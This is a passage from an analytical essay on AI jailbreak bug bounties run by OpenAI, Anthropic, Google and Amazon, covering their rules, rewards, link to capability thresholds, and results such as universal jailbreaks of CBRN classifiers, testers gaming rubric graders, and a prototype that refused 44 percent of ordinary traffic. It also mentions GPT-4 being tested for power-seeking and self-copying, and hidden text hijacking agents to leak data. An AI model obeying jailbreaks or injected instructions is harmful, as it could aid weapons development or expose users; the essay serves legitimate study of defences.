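The results mainly concerned people who meant no harm. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary by the event's researchers, who found that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. A user could therefore lead a model into a biased or false answer by accident. This is useful to know about a consumer product, but it has little bearing on whether a determined attacker could get past safeguards meant to stop a weapons project.

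The event also did not measure any one company's safeguards. The data did not identify which company's model had produced each reply, and the models differed greatly in their protections. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection. The organisers accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 entries submitted, or about 42 percent, although their slides give the rate as 45 percent. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

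DEF CON was still interested in everyday harms and honest disclosure in August 2024, the month Anthropic announced its bounty for universal jailbreaks. At the conference, 495 hackers tested a model called OLMo, and *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers paid cash to those who showed that OLMo's documentation needed correcting.

### Why OpenAI's first bounty excluded jailbreaks

OpenAI launched a bug bounty on 11 April 2023 with Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programs. Rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The rules excluded jailbreaks. SC Media confirmed at the time that they put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope".

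OpenAI would pay for a problem with a model's output only if it also caused a security breach that the company could verify directly. Other problems with a model's output had to be reported through a separate feedback form, without a reward. In a later version of the rules, OpenAI added that it might pay for academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

OpenAI justified the exclusion by the difficulty of repairing jailbreaks, and TechTarget quoted its further point that this often takes substantial research.

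Cost is another plausible reason. Several researchers had found ways past ChatGPT's safeguards shortly before the bounty opened, so paying for every jailbreak could have cost OpenAI a lot of money for flaws it already knew about. Anthropic's experience with repetitive insults from crowdworkers suggests that some people would have submitted as many small variations as the rules allowed.

The speed of judging reports also matters. SC Media reported that the program paid an average of $1,287.50 for 14 vulnerabilities on its first day, and that Bugcrowd accepted or rejected 75 percent of submissions within about three hours. Few people who handle bug reports know enough chemistry to assess a supposed nerve agent recipe at all, let alone that quickly.

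The later biology bounties avoid most of these difficulties because the company picks both the questions and the contestants. OpenAI did not open its public programs to jailbreaks in general. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* still excludes them and refers researchers to private campaigns on particular harms.

The 2023 exclusion is good evidence that OpenAI did not want to buy jailbreaks from the public, but only weak evidence that it ignored them, because it had already been using outside experts to test its models for months.

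### The terms of the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI began recruiting for its Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). OpenAI named 26 fields of interest in the announcement and welcomed others. The list included chemistry, biology, physics, cybersecurity, child safety, law, finance, political use, persuasion, fairness and bias, and languages, but not weapons or biosecurity. It is unclear from the list whether OpenAI wanted biologists to test if the model would help someone with a pathogen or to check that its answers about cell biology were sound.

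OpenAI looked for people with proven expertise in a relevant field, a strong interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from different countries and from groups that the technology industry had tended to exclude, and it favoured speakers of more than one language. It did not require technical ability. These criteria suit a company that wants to learn how its products might fail many kinds of users, but technical skill would have deserved more weight in a search for universal jailbreaks.

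The announcement gave no rate of pay. Members worked under NDAs, and some projects could remain confidential indefinitely, but members were free to publish their other research. OpenAI expected some to contribute only 5 to 10 hours in a year. It said it would choose people to fit each project and look for new perspectives in later ones. Looking for new perspectives is a sensible way to find fresh problems, but it fits poorly with having a standing group of testers who build up experience together.

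Five hours is very little time for a subject such as biological weapons. Two months earlier, Anthropic had estimated that experts on the subject and experts on language models would together need more than 100 hours to learn what a model could do in one dangerous field. A network could reach 100 hours by having ten people work ten hours each, but the result probably would not be as good, because each person would first have to learn how to work with the model.

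### Experts were already testing for weapons

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a company looking for more than offensive output. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, more than a year before it set up its red teaming network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), there were more than 50 of these experts, and their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, as well as fairness, law, education and healthcare. The spread of conventional and unconventional weapons was one of 12 risks the company examined.

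The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and with later ones that had some safeguards. Without safeguards, GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models. In one example from the report, an early version answered a request about making a dangerous chemical. OpenAI used material from the experts to train the model to refuse such requests, and the released version refused this one. OpenAI admitted that jailbreaks could still get past this training, and said it needed monitoring as a further defence.

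Some of the testing went beyond misuse by people. OpenAI asked experts about power-seeking, the possibility that an advanced system might try to gain influence or resources for its own ends. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

OpenAI acknowledged that most of its experts had a university education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its way of choosing them probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. That bias may help explain why biological weapons and power-seeking appeared on the list so early.

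Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, autonomy and power-seeking, while its tests of DALL-E 3, released later in 2023, focused more on misleading images, bias and how the model portrayed people. The DALL-E 3 testers also found jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit pictures.

The later product was thus tested for less catastrophic harms, the opposite of what we would expect if testing had moved steadily from bias towards weapons. OpenAI probably chose its subjects according to what each product could do. A picture generator might be used to deceive voters, but it is of little use to someone trying to grow a pathogen. More capable language models would therefore have led to some of the later attention to biology even if the companies' priorities had stayed the same.

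Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts is the closest of these early projects to the later bounties. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model with leading specialists. Anthropic first worked with experts to define which information was dangerous, how someone might combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be to pose a danger. The specialists then learned to question and jailbreak the model through a secure interface that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public version.

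They found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert's level. This was rare in most, but not all, of the areas they studied, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could let the attacker do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible for them. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and warned that the danger could become real within two to three years.

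Outsiders can't check that judgement properly because Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive. Its later evidence was mixed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* described a small experiment in which novices with access to the company's newest model did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic had already concluded that an attacker would often need many accurate answers. In the 2023 project, it also found that changes to training reduced harmful output and that classifiers could make it harder to collect a whole chain of expert answers. By July 2023 it had put both measures into its public model. Anthropic therefore had most of the reasoning behind a universal jailbreak bounty a year before it announced one.

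But the biosecurity project took only 150 hours, less than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Ganguli and colleagues report a pace of at least ten conversations an hour for crowdworkers, whose attacks would therefore have taken up to about 3,900 hours, some 26 times as long. Hours are a crude measure, since an hour from a specialist with decades of experience can reveal things that insults never would.

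Before mid-2024, selected experts were commissioned to test models for catastrophic misuse, but contests and crowd studies largely left it out. The size of this gap is uncertain because companies can publish a conversation about a biased answer far more safely than one about a pathogen. Anthropic, for example, publicly released its crowdworkers' attacks but kept its biosecurity findings private. The public record therefore probably makes the early programs look more focused on offensive language than they were.

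The later bounties differed from this earlier work more in the task they set than in their subject. In 2023, Anthropic's specialists mainly measured its model's knowledge, jailbreaking the model when they needed to. OpenAI asked GPT-4's testers to explore a long list of risks, and some of the versions they tested had partial safeguards. Neither project offered a prize for defeating a finished set of defences against biological misuse, so neither could show how long those defences would last against people who could earn money by breaking them.

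## How bounties came to target universal jailbreaks and biology

On 8 August 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. According to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic was already running a smaller program that paid invited researchers, through HackerOne, for finding safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) overlooked that program when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. The August program was new in requiring contestants to defeat one particular defence with a technique that worked across a set of harmful questions in fields such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity.

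Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that developers' earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many excluded them. He added that people broadly recognise that all deployed models are "jailbreakable to some extent". Limiting the reward to universal jailbreaks kept the cost down and made the result more informative if capable people tried and found none.

### Anthropic's programs

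To qualify for Anthropic's August 2024 bounty, a technique had to be repeatable and draw out many kinds of forbidden answers. For example, Axios reported that getting a model to reveal credit card details once, in a way nobody could reproduce, would not count. Applicants had eight days to request an invitation, and Anthropic planned to reply in the fall.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long, eight-level public contest to test its classifiers. HackerOne reports that Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak.

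Anthropic (2025) dropped cybersecurity from the next round, in May, and raised the top reward to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May. On 22 May, the company moved participants on to Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports from anyone who had seen a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or another public site. A 2026 forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, notes that the reporting form contained a specific biological weapons question but no promise of payment. The form was still open in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

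By then the private program paid up to $35,000 and covered only biological threats. Besides finding jailbreaks, Anthropic intends the program to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks, so a participant who fails to win may still provide useful data. Anthropic also wants to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating.

### OpenAI's programs

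OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent when it announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025. Applicants sent a short account of their experience and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from what it called a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". Testing began on 29 July.

OpenAI's September 2025 contest on GPT-5 kept the ten questions and the rewards but now required a winning prompt to get all ten answers "without prompting moderation". Under the July wording, a prompt could apparently win even if it triggered moderation. The new wording is closer to what a patient attacker needs, since they have to keep an account for a long time. But a technique that gets every answer and then triggers moderation now earns a partial award at most, even though an attacker might already have what they wanted.

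In April 2026, OpenAI restricted the contest to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, its coding application. The company removed chemistry and cut the list to five questions. It also dropped the $10,000 prize for a team that needed several prompts, which left only discretionary awards for anything less than a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI turned this contest into an ongoing private program on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July. OpenAI does not appear to have changed the terms since.

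The table lists the programs in order. Its last row is a cybersecurity program that Anthropic opened in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5.

| Date | Company | Model or system | Subject | Condition for the top reward | Top reward | Who could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | High-risk fields such as CBRN and cybersecurity | A new universal jailbreak that answers a set number of questions | $15,000 | Invited applicants |
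| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude with Constitutional Classifiers | CBRN | First to pass eight levels with one jailbreak | $20,000 | The public |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | CBRN | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | Earlier participants and invited applicants |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | First single prompt to get answers to all ten questions | $25,000 | Invited testers and accepted applicants |
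| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Invited testers and accepted applicants |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Latest Claude model with its live classifiers | Biology | A new universal jailbreak that gives detailed answers | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, at any time |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biology | First single prompt to get answers to all five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Invited testers and accepted applicants |
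| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models | Biology | A universal jailbreak of a preset challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants, at any time |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | No fixed condition; Anthropic reviews each report | Not announced | Security researchers, through HackerOne |

The March 2026 date is that of Anthropic's published rules. The company may have adopted some of them earlier.

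### Narrower subjects, higher rewards, longer programs

The main bounties narrowed in subject. Anthropic's went from CBRN and cybersecurity to CBRN and then to biology, and OpenAI's went from biology and chemistry to biology alone. But the Fable 5 program brought cybersecurity back in July 2026. Anthropic had split its original subject between separate programs, so its biology rules reflect only part of its interests.

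A fixed list of questions suits biology better than cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The classifiers should block the most dangerous requests, such as building ransomware, and allow harmless ones, such as fixing a known flaw. Requests between these extremes are harder to classify. Security professionals develop exploits and break into systems with the owner's permission, but a criminal may ask for the same help. Anthropic blocks most of this work for now because it can't reliably tell who is asking. It also blocks many lower-risk requests to leave a margin for error. A jailbreak that only got one of those lower-risk requests answered would matter little, so Anthropic needs to grade each report by how much the jailbreak would help an attacker.

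Rewards also rose, though less smoothly than the highest figures suggest. Anthropic's maximum went from $15,000 to $35,000 in about 19 months. OpenAI offered $25,000 in its first three contests before doubling it to $50,000. The sums are not quite comparable, because Anthropic offers its maximum for each new universal jailbreak and pays less for weaker answers, whereas OpenAI's first three contests paid the $25,000 only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. A runner-up who did equally good work might have received only a small discretionary award or nothing.

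OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five for its April 2026 contest but kept the reward the same. If a prompt has an 80 percent chance of getting a satisfactory answer to each question, and the chances are independent, it would get through ten questions in a single run about 11 percent of the time and through five about 33 percent of the time. On that assumption, the cut made the contest easier. However, the five questions may have been harder, and GPT-5.5 may have had better defences than GPT-5.

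I doubt the increases show that biology has become more important to the companies relative to other dangers, because payments for ordinary software flaws also rose. OpenAI's security bounty paid at most $20,000 when it opened in 2023. By November 2026 the company was offering up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI therefore pays half as much for a way to get weapons help from its newest model on every test question as for the best software flaw, and less than a third as much once bonuses are included.

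A bounty has to be large enough to attract people who could spend their time on something else, and software researchers have many other programs to choose from. The difference in rewards therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI considers a biological attack less serious than a data breach. The security program now has a five-tier loyalty scheme, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. OpenAI has announced nothing similar for biology, where keeping experienced people seems at least as valuable.

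Both companies moved from single contests to continuing programs, but Anthropic's path was less direct than the table suggests. Anthropic was already running a private bounty on released models before August 2024. It then used short rounds to test defences it had not yet launched, and returned to a continuing program once those defences were in use. It still runs occasional short programs on future classifiers. It makes sense to run a short contest when a company needs answers before a launch, then a continuing program afterwards, because each new model or classifier could reopen an old weakness.

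A continuing program can stop paying for attacks on an older model that people may still be using. After 27 July 2026, OpenAI would pay only for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, with further changes to follow.

### How capability thresholds created the need

The most convincing explanation for the focus on biology starts with the capability thresholds in the companies' safety policies. While a model is well below the threshold, a company can argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A jailbreak of such a model is embarrassing but probably not dangerous.

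That argument fails once a company can no longer rule out that its model has reached the threshold. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July, so each applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. From then on, both companies relied on their safeguards to justify releasing the model.

The companies therefore needed evidence that their safeguards would hold against people trying to bypass them, and a bounty can supply some of it. The threshold also determines the bounty's subject, since a company that has strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons has little reason to test them by trying to get a model to write insults.

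Anthropic's May 2025 round fits this account closely. Anthropic said that the classifiers under test were among the protections it had developed to help meet the ASL-3 standard, and that the bounty would contribute to months of stress-testing them. Anthropic also dropped cybersecurity from the scope in that round, as one would expect if the aim was to support a standard for CBRN weapons. When the company opened its public reporting form on 22 May, it defined the relevant ASL-3 misuse as getting information about biological threats. It later restricted the paid program to biology, which follows naturally from that definition.

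The first bounty fits less well, because Anthropic announced it nine months before applying ASL-3 to any model. Anthropic presented the program as a test of its next generation of safeguards and did not mention a threshold. Still, expecting to reach the threshold may have been enough to start the work. In 2023 Anthropic had warned that the danger from biology could become real within two to three years, and early in the May 2025 round it was still saying only that some future models might need ASL-3.

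OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before a "High" model goes on sale, but testers in its first biology bounty began work 12 days after OpenAI announced that the agent was already deployed. The GPT-5 contest also tested a deployed model. The bounties therefore came too late to inform the original decisions to release, and could only check afterwards whether those decisions had been sound. The evidence for release had to come from elsewhere, such as UK AISI's work on the agent.

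A company could also get the evidence a threshold requires from government institutes and specialist firms rather than a bounty, as OpenAI largely did before its launches. Thresholds explain the subject of the bounties and much of their timing, but it is harder to establish why a company chose a bounty.

By September 2026, OpenAI was citing outside jailbreak testing as evidence of a new model's safety. In the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The threshold explanation predicts this kind of use. But the claim combines internal and external work, so it does not show how much the bounty contributed.

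### Publicity, competition and government pressure

Publicity probably played some part. Anthropic gave Axios the story first in August 2024 and linked the program to its voluntary commitments to the White House. Those commitments included making it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and a bounty is an inexpensive way for a company to show it is keeping that promise. Anthropic also cited a code of conduct developed through the G7.

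But the programs are badly designed for publicity. The companies choose who takes part and forbid participants to discuss what they find, so there is little to report after the announcement. The announcement also has a practical use, since it helps recruit applicants. Publicity may explain the fanfare better than it explains the rules, because a company that mainly wanted attention would have no obvious reason to restrict a contest to one desktop application or to require that a prompt not trigger moderation.

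I think OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 in July 2026 because $25,000 was not attracting enough effort from testers, since the increase also covered GPT-5.5, a model already under test. Competition with Anthropic may also have played a part. OpenAI's first offer, in July 2025, matched the $25,000 that Anthropic had offered two months before, and Anthropic's maximum was $35,000 by March 2026. But OpenAI offered only $25,000 in April, a month after Anthropic published the higher figure, so matching Anthropic was probably not its main concern.

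Companies may soon have to compete harder for those testers. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. The relaunch came too late to explain the increases in the table.

Government pressure is the best explanation for Anthropic's cybersecurity program. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that, as the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to create a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks and to give chosen government bodies wider early access to some future models. Anthropic was also developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft,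 Google and other partners. The order of events strongly suggests that Anthropic was trying to prevent another suspension.

In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the security researcher Chema Alonso called the new program a major change in the importance given to jailbreaks. He contrasted it with OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT, whose public rules still excluded them. But both companies had been paying for biological jailbreaks in private for at least a year. The larger change in July 2026 was that Anthropic invited reports of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals can use the same techniques.

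### What other bounties leave out

Like OpenAI, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty, which its May 2026 rules limit to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Researchers can report jailbreaks by email, but those without an invitation to one of the private programs have no clear way to be paid for reporting a biological jailbreak.

Google takes the same position but does not offer a comparable biology bounty. Its dedicated AI program, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google wants to hear about these problems but does not think a vulnerability bounty is the right way to handle them. Cost is probably not the reason, since Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws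 in its AI products.

The program rewards attacks for their effects on users or on Google. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it covers attacks that make an AI system take a harmful action, leak private messages or reveal a model's confidential parameters. A hidden instruction might earn a reward if it caused a leak, but not on its own. This approach works well when the victim is a Google user but badly for weapons, where the person who tricks the model gets what they wanted and the harm falls on people who may never have used the product.

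An older set of rules, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, gives a narrower reason for refusing such reports, which is that the harmful answer is already available online. That reason is sensible for a single fact, as Anthropic also holds, but it doesn't justify excluding universal jailbreaks.

Amazon's bounty is closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the company announced a private bounty for its Nova models, with invitations to researchers to follow in 2026. *Amazon launches private AI bug bounty to strengthen Nova models*, a second-hand summary of the announcement, puts the rewards at $200 to $25,000 and lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and potential CBRN misuse among the subjects. Professional researchers and university teams would both take part. CyberScoop reported that Amazon had earlier paid more than $55,000 for 30 AI-related flaws through its public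 program, or about $1,800 each.

Amazon is a partial test of the threshold explanation because it also has thresholds, including one for CBRN weapons. It promises to apply suitable safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed one. A few months before the bounty, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model of its kind, could help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They used automated tests, expert red teaming and studies of how much the model improved people's performance.

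Amazon doesn't appear to have said that any Nova model had crossed a threshold before it announced the bounty, so a company can decide to pay for weapons-related jailbreaks without first reaching that point. But Amazon's program covered many kinds of flaws, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both activated stronger protections for particular models, paid for universal jailbreaks on a short list of biological questions. This difference fits the idea that crossing a threshold narrows a bounty the company might have run anyway, though three companies are too few to prove much.

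Alongside its bounty for biological jailbreaks, OpenAI runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, that covers dangers from agents and abuse of its services. OpenAI will pay, for example, when hidden text reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it hand over private data, or when someone finds a way to evade account bans. Ban evasion matters for catastrophic misuse because an attacker who can keep returning under new accounts has more time to find a jailbreak. The journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500, less than a sixth of what the biology program now offers.

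*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the Safety Bug Bounty as too narrow. When the post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also considers whether few people knew about the program or OpenAI defined valid reports narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

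The post also objects to the rule that a hijacking attack must work at least half the time, because terrorists would need only one successful jailbreak. The objection is persuasive for an agent that could leak someone's bank details in a single attempt, but weaker for biology, where Anthropic expects an attacker to need many correct answers over a long period. Even in biology, an unreliable technique could be dangerous if the attacker could easily retry and recognise a good answer.

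One of the post's proposals would give people with no record of past jailbreaks a way into the private programs. Applicants would attack a test system containing nothing sensitive and explain how their strategy changed along the way. A language model could do the first round of grading. The companies would still decide whom to trust with the biology questions, but they would have evidence of skill from people they didn't already know.

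## What the Anthropic and OpenAI contests found

Anthropic has published results for six versions of its safeguards that paid outsiders tried to break. They found a universal jailbreak for three of the six. OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025 but does not appear to have published any of the results.

### The first contest

The program that Anthropic announced in August 2024 became a two-month contest with ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their availability, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They included university professors, professional testers of language models and keen beginners. Anthropic told them how the defences were laid out, which a real attacker would have had to work out.

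Only 183 of the 405 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Someone could meet that threshold in an afternoon.

Anthropic estimated the testers' working time from usage logs. It divided the logs into blocks of equal length, counted the blocks in which each person used the system, and adjusted the totals using a survey of testers' self-reported hours. The best estimate was 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. Anthropic usually cites the cautious end of this range, "over 3,000 hours," but warns that testers may have overstated their hours.

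Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. For most of the contest, they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. The rest comes to a little under $20 per estimated hour of work, which is modest pay for a scarce skill.

### How Anthropic scored the answers

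Language models graded the contestants' answers. Anthropic first gave each question to models it had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse. A model then used their answers to write a rubric, a list of the key pieces of information that such answers usually contain. A grading model checked each contestant's answer against the rubric, gave points for the items it found, and compared the total with the average score of the unrestricted models' answers.

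Suppose a rubric has 20 items and the unrestricted answers contain 16 of them on average. A contestant's answer counts as a success if it contains at least eight, half that average. The score measures how much of the content of the unrestricted answers the contestant obtained, not whether the instructions would work.

Testers submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions in even half the usual detail. Nine reports answered more than six. Anthropic also applied a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. By that standard, the best report answered five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

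Whether the first contest produced a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic's looser definition requires success on only a majority of the questions. Nine reports arguably meet it if answers need only half the detail, but none does if they need full detail. "No universal jailbreak" is accurate by the standard Anthropic set in advance, but it understates how far the testers got.

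The stricter result may also understate what the testers could have done. Anthropic paid them as soon as an answer reached half the usual detail, so they had little reason to keep improving it. The company acknowledges that the testers might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

Some of the high scores, however, probably overstate the danger. When Anthropic examined the most successful reports, it concluded that testers had mainly exploited the grading. Some answers earned points because they were so long, and others contained general science that happened to match the rubric. Anthropic thinks many of them would have been much less useful than their scores imply. That is plausible, but a grader that rewards padding may also miss a short, dangerous answer, and Anthropic accepts that the rubric could have produced errors in both directions.

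The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. A company could therefore make its safeguards look much stronger or weaker by changing a few questions. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. That is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well a secret list meets that test.

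One reported jailbreak at first seemed to get every question answered. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had set up the system, which let up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. The company did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier itself had worked. The difference would not have mattered to an attacker, though, and finding such mistakes is one of the more useful things a contest on a complete system can do.

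### A prototype that refused almost half of all requests

The system in the first contest, which Anthropic had deliberately designed to put robustness first, would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Almost all of those refused requests were harmless, and that is too many for a commercial chatbot to refuse. A good contest result means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it, because a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak.

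Anthropic later built classifiers that interfered much less with ordinary use. One, for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Another covered the same subjects as the contest and wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. But the 183 testers never attacked either one. The evidence that they resist attacks came from automated tests, including a replay of attacks from the contest. Anthropic notes that the replay may be unrepresentative because the testers had aimed at a different system.

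The replay did show that the classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training. Anthropic ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the model. About 16 percent got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, and about 14 percent from one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier that reads inputs cut the figure to 2 percent, and adding a second one that reads outputs cut it to 0.5 percent.

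The 16 percent is surprisingly low, since a model with no safety training should answer nearly anything. Anthropic says the likely reason is that testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that many no longer asked for the forbidden information. Most of the attempts in the contest would therefore have failed even without any safeguards.

### The public demo

The public contest in February 2025 used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block content about chemical weapons. Each of the eight levels had one question, and an automatic grader told contestants whether they had passed. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or about 11 hours per person.

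Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. HackerOne reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid both promised prizes and gave the remaining two entrants $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

The figure of 339 probably understates how many people tried, because it apparently leaves out anyone who failed the first level. Anthropic's published chart of how many users passed each level shows 339 passing the first and six passing the seventh.

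The automatic grader refused to grade about 10 percent of submissions on the fourth question. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had stopped at the seventh level, in case an error had denied them a place. Still, correcting the grader would have changed only 0.26 percent of all decisions, so grading errors are unlikely to have kept many people from winning.

The first contest lasted two months without a winner, while the demo produced one in a week. This does not show that the defences had become weaker, because Anthropic had changed several things at once. The demo had fewer questions, all in one field, and gave contestants much faster feedback. Its classifiers were probably also less likely to refuse harmless requests than the prototype's, which would have made attacks easier.

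### What no successes among 183 testers can rule out

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If each of the 183 active testers in the first contest had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³.

If p were 5 percent, all 183 would fail less than once in 10,000 contests, so the result rules out a chance that high. If p were 0.1 percent, they would all fail about 83 percent of the time, so the result is no evidence against it. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a complete failure would happen 5 percent of the time, and to treat anything higher as unlikely. Solving (1 − p)¹⁸³ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percent per tester. (Dividing 3 by the number of testers gives nearly the same answer.)

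If each of 339 people had a 1.6 percent chance of success, five or six would succeed on average. The demo produced one universal jailbreak, or two counting the borderline case. The first contest's results were therefore compatible with more successes than the demo produced.

One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3 percent. If that had been the true rate in the first contest, all 183 testers would still have failed about 58 percent of the time, even though a universal jailbreak was there to be found.

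These figures are only a guide, because the assumptions behind them are false. The testers did not all have the same chance of success, yet the calculation gives someone who sent 15 queries and gave up the same weight as someone who worked every evening for two months. If only 40 of the 183 worked long enough to have a realistic chance, the upper limit for each of them rises from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

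The testers were also not independent. Many probably started from the same well-known techniques, and people who try the same things tend to fail together, so their failures provide less information than the same number of independent searches would. Successes can also cluster if contestants share ideas. All four demo winners finished in the last two days, which may be because ideas had spread or because the task took most of a week.

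Finally, the contests tested different classifiers with different questions, so a success rate from one doesn't strictly apply to the other. Counting hours instead of people doesn't solve this, but it partly accounts for uneven effort. The first contest's 4,720 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours, which would give about two successes in the demo's 3,700 hours. Whether measured by people or hours, the first contest showed little more than that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were uncommon among the people Anthropic had recruited.

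### Anthropic's later rounds

Anthropic's January 2026 paper reports four more rounds of bounty testing, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each round used eight CBRN questions and the same kind of rubric. Anthropic gives no dates for the rounds, but the first tested classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the May 2025 contest did, so its results probably come from that contest, perhaps combined with other testing.

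The paper calls a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions at half the usual detail. The table lists these separately from techniques that got answers to all eight. The testers estimated the times themselves.

| Model under test | Queries | Answered at least six questions | Answered all eight | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight |
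| Claude Opus 4, first version of the defences | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
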